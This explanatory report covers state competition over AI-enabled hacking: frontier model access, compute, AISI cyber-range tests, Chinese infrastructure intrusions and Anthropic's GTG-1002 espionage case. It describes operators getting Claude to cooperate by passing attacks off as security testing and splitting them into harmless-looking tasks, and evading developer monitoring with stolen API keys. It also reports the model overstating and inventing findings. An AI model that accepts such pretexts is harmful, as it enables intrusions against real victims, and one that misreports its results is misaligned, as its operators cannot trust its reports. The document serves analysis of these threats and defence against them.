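# Geopolitical competition over AI-enabled cyber capability: state access to frontier models, compute races and the security of critical infrastructure

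## How AI changes hacking, and why states compete over it

Hacking means getting into computers without permission by exploiting weaknesses in them or in the habits of the people who run them. States hack one another to steal secrets and, more rarely, to cause damage. For a long time, the number of skilled people a government employed was the main limit on how much hacking it could do. AI is loosening that limit because frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can now find flaws in software and carry out much of a break-in with little human help. They can also help defenders find the same flaws first. Nearly all frontier models come from companies in the United States and China, so most other governments rely on models they don't control.

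### The stages of an intrusion

An intruder usually starts with reconnaissance, which means working out which of an organisation's machines face the internet, what software they run and who works there. The intruder then looks for a flaw, which may be a programming mistake or just a factory-set password that nobody changed. A programming mistake that the software's maker does not yet know about, and so has not fixed, is a zero-day. Working code that uses a flaw to gain access or control is an exploit. The first machine an intruder gets into is often useful only for the credentials on it (passwords, keys, login tokens), which open other machines. Moving from machine to machine in this way is called lateral movement. The intruder continues until they reach the target of the operation, then either copies data from it or shuts it down.

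Until 2025, attackers used language models mostly as assistants, to write more convincing phishing messages, write malware faster, translate text and research targets, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of what dependence on foreign AI means for national security. Attackers then began to use agents, which are models set up to work towards a goal over many steps using software tools. In September 2025 the American developer Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. An agent did the reconnaissance, found and exploited flaws, harvested credentials, moved through networks and sorted the stolen data, and its human operators stepped in at a few decision points.

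AI can therefore help at every stage, but unevenly. The clearest gain is in volume, because an agent can probe many targets at once and continuously. The models of early 2026 did much worse at reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from the finished product) and at managing several processes at once. They were also noisy and fairly easy to detect. The agent in the 2025 campaign overstated its findings and made some up, so people had to check them.

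Woodward and Rogoyski also point out that attackers in the campaigns they reviewed got in through ordinary weaknesses: unpatched software, default passwords and services left open to the internet. In August 2026, they concluded that AI did not yet create access to well-maintained networks. Test results from December make that conclusion less reliable.

### Espionage, pre-positioning and disruption

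Spying on a network and attacking it can begin with the same steps. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, separates intelligence gathering from attacks that disrupt, destroy or subvert a system, and notes that they differ in intent, not technique. Pre-positioning, which means gaining hidden access to a network in peacetime to be able to disrupt it in a crisis, falls between the two. A power company that discovers a foreign intruder who has stolen nothing may be unable to tell whether the intruder is there to spy or to prepare for sabotage.

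Which machines the intruder has reached also matters. An ordinary office network holds email, files and accounts, while operational technology consists of computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and switchgear. Causing a precise physical effect requires knowledge of the equipment as well as the computers. Slayton argues that engineers pass much of this knowledge to one another without writing it down, so an attacker needs human spying to obtain it. Her example is Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used against Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities. By her estimate, it probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and it delayed the nuclear programme by less than three months.

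That argument applies to subtle sabotage, but it applies less to crude disruption. Ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays, has halted fuel pipelines and health services, and the criminals behind it did not need to understand industrial equipment such as centrifuges.

### Closed models, open weights and compute

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and gives customers access only through its own service, so it can watch for misuse, ban users, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer permanently loses those options, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British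 government body that tests frontier models.) Users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. It also means that nobody can take the model away from a hospital or ministry that depends on it. The best open-weight models have so far trailed the best closed ones by some months on AISI's hacking tests.

AI needs compute, meaning chips and processing time, for both training and inference. Training creates the model and takes so much compute that few organisations can afford it. Inference is running the finished model, which costs money for every task. Developers measure inference in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. An agent on a long job uses millions of tokens as it tries things, fails and retries.

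A model's success at hacking depends heavily on its inference budget, the number of tokens it can use on a task. AISI tested models with the security firm Irregular and reports in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that the models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same absolute amount, so further gains became more expensive, but an average attempt cost only about $10.

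Extra inference compute can only partly make up for a weaker model, so top performance still requires a lot of both training and inference compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Californian AI safety institute MIRI, estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much inference compute to compensate, and that the gains from extra inference eventually flatten out.

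### How evaluators measure hacking ability

The simplest tests are short, self-contained puzzles in which a model must break into one system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI uses them to estimate the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that this length has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its estimate of eight months a few months earlier. The next two models AISI tested exceeded even the faster trend. AISI warns that its longest tasks are few and that it timed human experts on only some of them, so the exact doubling time is less reliable than the overall upward trend.

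Exploit benchmarks test a single stage of an attack. In ExploitBench, which NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) uses, the model is given a known vulnerability and has to develop a complete working exploit for it. The test set is 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A high score shows skill at exploiting known flaws, but the benchmark doesn't measure whether the model can find flaws or what it would do once inside a network.

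To test the whole chain, evaluators build cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four segments. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance through stolen credentials and lateral movement to the theft of data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no tested model finished on a budget of less than 30 million tokens, so a test with a smaller budget would have recorded a failure caused mainly by the budget.

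Scores on this range are easy to misread because AISI usually gives the average number of steps completed, and a model that stops at step 16 has stolen nothing. The range is also an easy target. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* acknowledges that the range has no active defenders or defensive software, and that models face no penalty for setting off alarms. A separate range, "Cooling Tower", covers operational technology.

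In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises the country on digital defence, published *Why Cyber Defenders Need to Be Ready for Frontier AI*. The post described a trend that officials later quoted: in eighteen months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a realistic simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. As Woodward and Rogoyski relay the figures, the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as its counterpart eighteen months before, and a full attempt cost about £65. No public model completed the whole attack. A day's hire of a human penetration tester costs many times as much as one of these attempts.

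That changed in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32 steps. A later version also completed Cooling Tower. AISI then built harder ranges. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest of these in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders planted no route in, so the models had to find their own. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so an ordinary customer would not get the same performance, but a state that trains its own models or steals someone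 else's weights might. The NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

### Does AI favour the attacker?

Long before AI, scholars of international relations argued that states have less reason to strike when technology helps defenders more than attackers. On land, the rule of thumb is that an invader needs three times the defender's forces. Many officials and analysts believe that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, though *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) finds no consensus. The usual argument for an attacker's advantage is that an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender must guard them all. The bigger and more complex the system, the more flaws it contains, and the less likely the defender is to find and patch every one before an attacker finds one.

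Slayton replies that this account of a race leaves out the organisations that run it. A software company can check for common errors before it releases a product. A defender has complete access to its own system, while an attacker has only a few ways in, and a well-run organisation scans and updates continually. She proposes comparing the benefit of attacking with the benefit of defending, each minus its cost. The result depends on who is attacking whom and for what, so she thinks it makes no sense to ask whether cyberspace as a whole favours attack or defence. She attributes much of attackers' apparent built-in advantage to their simpler goals and to bad management by defenders.

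AI directly affects her calculations because it makes skilled labour cheaper, and skilled labour was the main cost for both sides in the Stuxnet case. Which side gains more then depends on who can put the models to use. Woodward and Rogoyski expect well-resourced defenders to benefit and poorer organisations with old systems to fall further behind. Lohn worked through nine arguments for each side and also reached no single answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that defensive tools for finding flaws may help attackers too.

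There is now some moderately encouraging real-world evidence. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American technology firms early access to Mythos Preview for defensive work, but its terms excluded Chinese and Russian companies. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared the two groups. Firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the excluded firms, and took no longer to fix them. The chance that attackers were already exploiting a flaw when it became public fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms.

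The share fell largely because the firms disclosed many more flaws that nobody had exploited, while the number of exploited flaws stayed the same. The safer conclusion is that the additional disclosures did not give attackers new openings. Mosk also tracks when a company issues a fix, but not whether its customers install it. And these firms are among the best-resourced defenders in the world, unlike a small water utility.

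### Producer states and dependent states

Woodward and Rogoyski describe the United States and China as producer states and all other countries as dependent states, to varying degrees. The two producers control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. They compete because even a few months' lead can let the side with the better model find software flaws first, then patch them at home or exploit them abroad.

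A dependent state worries instead that its adversaries may attack with frontier models while its own defenders lose access to theirs because of a price rise, a chip shortage or another government's decision. A government decision already cut off access in June 2026, when an American export order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, including from allies. China could also restrict its companies' future models, which makes Chinese open-weight releases a less reliable backup, although copies already downloaded would keep working. Companies can deny access without a government order, as Anthropic did when its own terms kept Chinese and Russian firms from using Mythos.

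How urgent this is depends on how much defenders need the best models. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, and a country can fix those without a frontier model. In a forecast to 2027, the NCSC expected that only highly capable states would use AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term, and that most other groups would adapt commercial and open-source models. These are both reasons not to panic, but they offer little reassurance if the gap between the best models and the rest starts to determine who finds serious flaws first.

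Almost no dependent state can train models at the leaders' pace. Their more modest options are to run open-weight models on domestic hardware, pool resources with neighbours, and negotiate guarantees of access. The history of satellite navigation suggests that such guarantees would offer little reassurance. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, though an ally throughout, built its own system, as did China, and Russia revived an old one, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises about AI will be even harder to believe, because the models belong to private companies that answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their governments.

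## Volt Typhoon: Chinese access to American power, water and telecoms

American officials feared Chinese sabotage of critical infrastructure before capable AI agents existed. They worry most about Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored Chinese group that Microsoft named in 2023 after finding it in networks on Guam and elsewhere in the United States. No public evidence suggests that the group needed AI to break in, so its intrusions are a baseline for judging how much new AI models add to attackers' capabilities.

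### What the agencies found

In February 2024 CISA, the US agency that helps protect civilian networks, issued a warning about the group jointly with the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence (CISA, 2024). The federal bodies responsible for energy, water and transport security also signed it, as did agencies from Australia, Canada, Britain and New Zealand. The NSA lists the victims as communications, energy, transport, water and wastewater organisations. The intruders had stayed in some victims' networks for at least five years, according to the warning, as quoted in TechTarget's *CISA Volt Typhoon had access to some US targets for 5 years*.

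The intruders lasted so long partly because they used a technique called living off the land, which the agencies consider the group's hallmark, according to Industrial Cyber's *Global security partners issue cybersecurity advisory on state-sponsored Chinese hacker group*. They log in with stolen credentials and use the administrative tools that came with the system, rather than installing malware that security software might recognise. The logs then show an administrator running ordinary commands. To notice anything wrong, a defender has to know what that administrator normally does and when, and a small water utility may not keep sufficiently detailed records.

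The group also hid the origin of its traffic by routing it through a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, in this case mostly old office and home routers. According to Digital Watch's *Intelligence advisory*, the US government dismantled the botnet shortly before the warning. This took away one way for the group to hide its traffic but did not remove it from its victims' networks.

The agencies concluded that the group was pre-positioning itself so that it could move from office networks into operational technology and disrupt services during a major crisis. They inferred this from its behaviour and its choice of victims, such as water utilities, which have few secrets worth years of effort. At one utility, according to the advisory, the intruders spent nine months working their way to a server next to the control systems, where they could look up saved connections to treatment plants,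 wells and an electrical substation. The group also stole diagrams and documents about switchgear and other control equipment.

Officials usually have a crisis over Taiwan in mind. American forces would operate from Guam in a war over the island, and cutting power, water or communications there or on the US mainland could delay them or turn the public against the war. In a report on Chinese military power, the Pentagon singled out Taiwan among the partners that Chinese hacking threatens, according to The Cipher Brief's *Defense Department Report Highlights Cyber Threat from China*. The Australian Signals Directorate's fact sheet for executives, *PRC State-Sponsored Cyber Activity*, describes the trigger for disruption more broadly, as rising tension or military conflict with the United States and its allies. Canada's cyber agency thought the direct threat to Canadian infrastructure was probably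 lower than the threat to American infrastructure, but the two countries' systems are so closely connected that a disruption in one would probably affect the other.

This interpretation is persuasive, but it is still an inference. Nobody has published a Chinese plan or order, and no public report describes the group switching anything off. China denies involvement. In 2024 its foreign ministry said that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware gang, and a Chinese state cybersecurity centre accused American agencies of inventing the story. Those denials lost some credibility in April 2025, when The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. Most of the Americans present took this as an admission.

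### Salt Typhoon and the telecoms companies

Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, sought information. In 2024 American officials disclosed that it had broken into telecoms companies, and that December the White House put the number at at least nine. The group stole customers' call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government and politics. It also copied information that phone companies handle for court-ordered surveillance, which could help a foreign spy service learn whom American investigators are watching.

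Two years on, the United States still could not say with confidence that the intruders were gone, according to *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS presents Salt Typhoon as a feat of espionage and Volt Typhoon as a demonstration that China could sabotage American military installations overseas.

Access for spying and access for sabotage overlap. Someone who can copy traffic from a telecoms network may also be able to shut parts of it down, and Volt Typhoon was also inside communications companies. Officials tell the two apart largely by the victim's value to a spy, which is high for a national phone company and very low for a small-town water utility. Salt Typhoon appears again in accounts of the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026.

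### China's hacking apparatus and American weakness

China can sustain campaigns on this scale partly because its government gets infrastructure, tools and operational help from a network of contractors, universities and technology firms. It has built up this network under Xi Jinping, while also modernising its military and intelligence cyber units. Matthew Ferren describes this system in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat*, and argues that methods effective against criminal networks will not work against it.

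The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published *The Cyber Gap* in September 2026. In it, Ferren, Segal and Doshi judge that China's cyber apparatus now rivals that of the United States in sophistication and scale. They blame America's exposure on technology companies that sell poorly secured products, infrastructure owners that have put off modernising, and unsteady government policy. Ferren is harsher about the current government in *Trump's Cyber Strategy Falls Short on China*, also published by the Council. He notes that the White House strategy has four pages of substance, about a seventh of the length of its 2023 predecessor, and takes its brevity partly as a sign that the institutions behind it are weakening.

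Ferren and colleagues also say that American attempts at deterrence have failed. US hacking operations have disrupted individual Chinese campaigns without much reducing China's overall capacity, and the intrusions continue. That judgment is fair for the intrusions, but it is much harder to say whether the United States has deterred China from using its access to cause damage. The two countries have not been at war, and China's restraint so far would look the same whether it feared retaliation or was waiting for a war.

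The study's strategy has four parts:

- **Visibility.** The government should require major technology providers to share what they know about Chinese campaigns, put sensors on the systems that control physical infrastructure, and set up a national system for sharing threat information in real time.
- **Costs.** It should carry out more offensive operations against Chinese campaigns and more court-authorised takedowns, and prepare credible sanctions, export controls and joint measures with allies.
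- **Resilience.** It should make vendors liable for insecure products, use AI to harden software, and enforce minimum security standards in critical sectors.
- **Federal capacity.** It should rebuild the agencies that would have to do all this, since the other three parts depend on them.

The study predicts that China will keep finding ways in even with all four in place. Its aim is to make intrusions require more resources and to stop a single one from spreading to thousands of other victims. It describes this as urgent because AI models can now find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them, and because it estimates that America's AI lead over China is only months.

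Faster patching would help less against Volt Typhoon than that argument implies. It can stop an intruder from entering through a known flaw, but an intruder already inside with a valid password does not need another flaw. The proposed sensors seem better suited to this group, provided that someone at the utility has time to review what they record.

### From access to physical damage

An intruder in a utility's office network is still several steps from causing a blackout. The control systems may sit on a separate network. They come from many manufacturers, can be decades old, and often use their own communication protocols, so an attack built for one plant may not work at another.

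The intruder also has to know what the equipment does at that site. A controller stores settings as numbers, and changing one might open a valve, trip an alarm or do nothing noticeable. Plants usually have safety devices, such as pressure-relief valves, that work without the main controller. An attacker who wants to destroy a machine has to understand how all of these work together. As Slayton argued about Stuxnet, engineers never write some of that knowledge down.

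Staff can also operate equipment by hand. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by remotely opening circuit breakers. Workers went to the substations and closed the breakers manually, which restored power within hours. This works only where a utility still has manual controls and enough people who know how to use them.

Most attackers who reach industrial equipment don't do anything sophisticated with it. Researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky call many recent attempts "timid, lazy, or clumsy", according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). In an attack on a food plant, which the security firm Profero attributes to an Iranian state-directed group, the intruder locked the operators out by changing the central controller's password. In another case, an attacker erased a controller's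 configuration. Either action can stop production and requires little understanding of the machinery.

The attack on Polish energy sites on 29 December 2025 shows that a more capable attacker can damage industrial equipment without causing an outage. During severe winter weather, it hit more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. It damaged office computers as well as industrial equipment, but disrupted only communications, according to *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026). Electricity and heat kept flowing, and the farms continued to generate power after their operators lost remote contact with them.

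The attackers used wipers, malware that destroys data. CERT Polska, the Polish computer emergency team, analyses two of them in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* and suspects that a language model helped write the one used against the manufacturer. There is no public evidence that an AI agent ran the attack.

Poland's case also shows how slowly facts about such attacks come out. CERT Polska attributed the attack to a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, while the security firms ESET and Dragos pointed with moderate confidence to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026). In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the attackers had also targeted a second heat and power plant in the same month as the first attack. Their route, which investigators had not seen before, was through a private APN, a closed mobile data network that companies use to connect remote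 equipment. That investigation alone took more than three months.

### What AI adds

AISI's Cooling Tower range is still the most direct public test of AI against industrial systems. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system. The version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI first tested in April 2026 failed to complete it. AISI points out that the model got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network, so the failure is weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment.

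A newer version of the model, which AISI reported on in May, completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and the much longer corporate range, The Last Ones, in six of ten. With so few attempts, the true success rate on Cooling Tower could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Still, the result shows that a model can carry out the whole attack chain without help, at least where nobody is defending the network.

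The usefulness of a 30% success rate depends on the attacker. It may be enough for a criminal who can move on to another victim. A state that has spent five years hiding in a power company has more to lose, since one failed attempt could alert the operators and expose access it was saving for a war. AISI's range does not penalise failed attempts in this way.

The result is also seven months old, and AISI does not appear to have published a newer test on an industrial range. The GPT-6 models succeeded on Zero Energy in December, but that range simulates a research company's network, so it is only indirect evidence about power stations. Still, the best current models would probably do better than three in ten, because the early version of Mythos failed in the IT sections of Cooling Tower and models have since become much better at that kind of work.

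The security company Alias Robotics reports in *Inside the Dragos OT CTF 2025* that its AI agent solved 32 of 34 challenges in a contest on industrial systems and finished in the top ten. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and contest puzzles are easier to retry than an attack on a working plant. Still, the result suggests that industrial equipment is not in itself too difficult for AI agents.

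*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the security firm Irregular's September 2026 test of a newer OpenAI model, which was not specific to industrial systems. The model's average success rate rose from its predecessor's 94% to 100% on simulated network attacks, and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws. On evasion it rose only from 51% to 52%, and the model did not break into fully hardened targets. Long-term pre-positioning like Volt Typhoon's depends on staying hidden, so an agent with these abilities would be more useful for getting into many networks quickly than for remaining undetected in one for five years.

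AI may help Volt Typhoon most with learning how a particular site works. The group has already stolen engineering documents, and a model could work out from thousands of pages of diagrams and manuals which controller runs which pump, far faster than a team of analysts could. It could not find what the engineers never wrote down, and its conclusions would be hard to check without touching the real equipment.

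No public case appears to show AI causing physical disruption. That is only mildly reassuring, because the public didn't learn about the second Polish plant for more than seven months, and investigators may not be able to tell from a victim's logs whether a person or a model entered a command.

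## GTG-1002: a state espionage campaign run largely by Claude

Even where a victim's logs are no help, the company that runs the model keeps records of its own. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its programming agent, and over the next ten days mapped an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. (GTG stands for "generative threat group", Anthropic's label for attackers who misuse AI.)

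The campaign targeted large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. It banned the accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and shared what it learned with the authorities. The company believes this was the first documented large-scale attack to run mostly without people, a claim that drew most of the criticism.

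### What Claude did and what people decided

The operators first built software that split an attack into small tasks, passed them to copies of Claude and tracked the results. They got Claude to cooperate by passing the operation off as legitimate security testing and giving it tasks that looked harmless on their own.

A person then specified a target, and Claude worked through the stages of an intrusion, from reconnaissance to sorting the stolen data by its intelligence value. It also kept written records, so the operators could resume after a break or hand the work over to colleagues. Anthropic saw signs that the group passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

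People made the riskiest decisions. They chose the targets, decided when to move from studying a network to attacking it, approved the use of stolen credentials, and had the final say on which data to take. According to Anthropic's shorter summary, they made perhaps four to six of these decisions per campaign.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It inferred this rough figure from the speed and volume of requests and from patterns of activity. In one of the report's two examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes. People account for only about 3 to 5% of the time in these examples, but Anthropic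 credits them with 10 to 20% of the total effort. The difference presumably reflects work on choosing targets and checking results.

None of these figures seems to count the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people did this work and that it was the hardest part, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. Claude therefore let a few skilled people do the work of a larger team, which is a big change for an intelligence service short of hackers, but the campaign still required their skills.

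### False results and ordinary tools

Claude's false results included credentials that did not work and public information presented as secret. Checking for these errors used up some of the time the operators had saved.

Toby Murray, a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, suggests that these errors may explain why so few of the attacks succeeded (Murray 2025, *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*). Good defences could also explain it, and Anthropic does not say why the other attempts failed. A handful of successes in 30 attempts is still a decent result for the attackers when each attempt takes so little of a person's time.

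The false results are probably less of an obstacle now. The GPT-6 models consistently beat AISI's Zero Energy range, which they could hardly have done if they had kept acting on credentials they had invented.

The group used mostly open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and wrote little malware of its own. The flaw in Anthropic's first example was a type web developers have known about for years. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used American catalogue of hacking methods, lists most of the steps under ordinary headings such as scanning and the use of valid accounts.

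Anyone can download the same tools, which left critics unimpressed but is also a reason to expect imitators. By September 2026, Anthropic had found similar set-ups among state spies, criminals and a lone political activist, and some of them used frameworks that are free to download (Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026)).

### The dispute over the evidence

Public reports on intrusions usually include indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attacker's servers or the digital fingerprints of its malware. Other organisations can search their own records for these to check whether they were also victims. Murray points out that Anthropic published none. The company also did not name the targets or explain how it had identified the hackers, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). The news site BleepingComputer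 asked for technical details and got no answer, according to its article in the AI Incident Database.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained about the missing indicators and added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf ones that defenders could already detect. The missing indicators matter somewhat less if defenders' existing software catches the tools anyway, but defenders would still have wanted the server addresses to check whether this group had targeted them.

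Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but asked how much of the work needed AI at all. Ordinary scanning software is also faster than any person, so speed alone is little evidence that it did. Anthropic's summary also misstated the speed at first, describing thousands of requests per second. The company corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second.

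Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them publicly. He also told CyberScoop that the company blamed China because the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the interests of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The operators also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are easy to fake, so the overlaps are stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published them. Klein said there was more that he could not disclose. The MITRE entry calls the group "likely China nexus", but it relies on Anthropic's account, so it is not independent confirmation.

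Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused people who want "regulatory capture" of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. Anthropic has a commercial interest in people believing that its models are powerful and that closed models are safer. Meta had an interest too, because it had released open-weight models. But if Anthropic had invented the campaign as advertising, it would probably not have reported that its own safeguards failed or that its model made up passwords.

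Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, rejected the accusation the day after the report came out. He said he was not familiar with the specifics, called such accusations groundless and said that China opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025)). He offered no counter-evidence, but Anthropic had published little that anyone could refute.

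A year later, the broad claim that a model can do most of an intrusion looks sound, because AISI has since observed models doing so on its cyber ranges. The attribution to the Chinese state is plausible, but outsiders cannot verify it or Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic has since become more open, and its September 2026 report includes indicators of compromise for several cases.

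### What a closed model lets its developer see

GTG-1002 ran its attacks through the service of Anthropic, a company in the United States, the country China spies on most. Every instruction to Claude and every result passed through Anthropic's systems, so the company could connect tasks that looked harmless separately, ban the accounts and warn victims, some of whom may not have known they had been breached. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer has no such record.

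Google learned even more about MuddyWater, an Iranian state-sponsored group, when it asked Google's Gemini model for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. Google used these to disrupt the campaign, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025).

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she would have expected a Chinese state group to build something in-house rather than risk using Claude. She suspects that the hackers wanted Anthropic to catch them, as a message to Washington about what China can do.

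That seems unlikely, because the group tried to hide what it was doing, and it wasn't the only Chinese group to use Claude. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese hackers had used Claude against telecoms providers and government databases in Vietnam. Its 2026 report describes Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who used Claude to look for flaws in security products and network equipment. One of their automated workflows found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The simpler explanation is that Claude was better than the alternatives and these groups thought it was worth the risk of losing their accounts.

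Anthropic noticed GTG-1002 only after sustained activity, when some of the intrusions had already succeeded. Banning an account does not remove an intruder from a victim's network, and the operators kept their framework, which they could presumably connect to another model.

Attackers can also hide behind real customers. In spring 2026 the political activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners, who also paid for it.

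A developer also sees only how its own models are used. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, writes in *Dark models* (2026) that the companies behind Chinese models do not report criminal misuse of them. Public reports therefore mostly describe attackers who used American closed models and got caught. A rise in such cases could mean more attacks or just better detection.

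The arrangement also favours the United States over its allies. An American company saw the campaign first and chose whom to tell. A ministry in a dependent state cannot see attacks on its own networks in this way, and may learn of one only if a foreign company tells it.

### Russian, Iranian and North Korean groups

In November 2025 Microsoft said that Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had significantly increased their use of AI to organise attacks on the United States, according to The Star. Most of the cases that developers published in 2025 were much less ambitious than GTG-1002. OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes attackers who "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and gain no new offensive abilities from the company's models.

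North Korean groups used the models largely to make money. One group that steals cryptocurrency asked Gemini where wallet software keeps its data, tried to get it to write code for the theft, and had it write excuses in Spanish for rescheduling meetings. Another researched exploits, probably for browsers and for the devices that connect a network to the internet. Google disabled both groups' accounts. OpenAI's June 2025 report describes people who used its models to prepare fraudulent applications for remote IT jobs. Their methods resembled known North Korean schemes, but the company could not establish who or where they were. That October, it banned Korean-language accounts used to work on malware and phishing, and found overlaps with an earlier campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions (OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025)).

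The Iranian cases are closer to traditional spying. A government-backed group called APT42 used Gemini to write phishing messages that impersonated staff of well-known think tanks, to translate specialist texts and to research Israeli defence. It also tried to build a tool that would answer plain-language questions about stolen or collected personal data, such as who owns a phone number or where someone has travelled, though Google Threat Intelligence Group does not report that the tool worked. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that in late 2025 the group was using AI to search for official email addresses.

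In June 2025, Google found that APT28, a group backed by the Russian government, was using malware against Ukraine that contacted a language model while it ran. The model wrote commands for collecting documents and information about the computer, and the malware carried them out unchecked. Google had not seen malware do this in a live operation before. The model was Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, but the malware reached it through the American hosting platform Hugging Face, probably with stolen access codes. Because the group had not set up its own copy of the model, an American company could still cut off its access.

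By May 2026, Google had also found a criminal group with a zero-day exploit that Google believed AI had helped to develop, and had reported strong Chinese and North Korean interest in using AI to find flaws (*Adversaries leverage AI for vulnerability exploitation, augmented operations, and initial access*).

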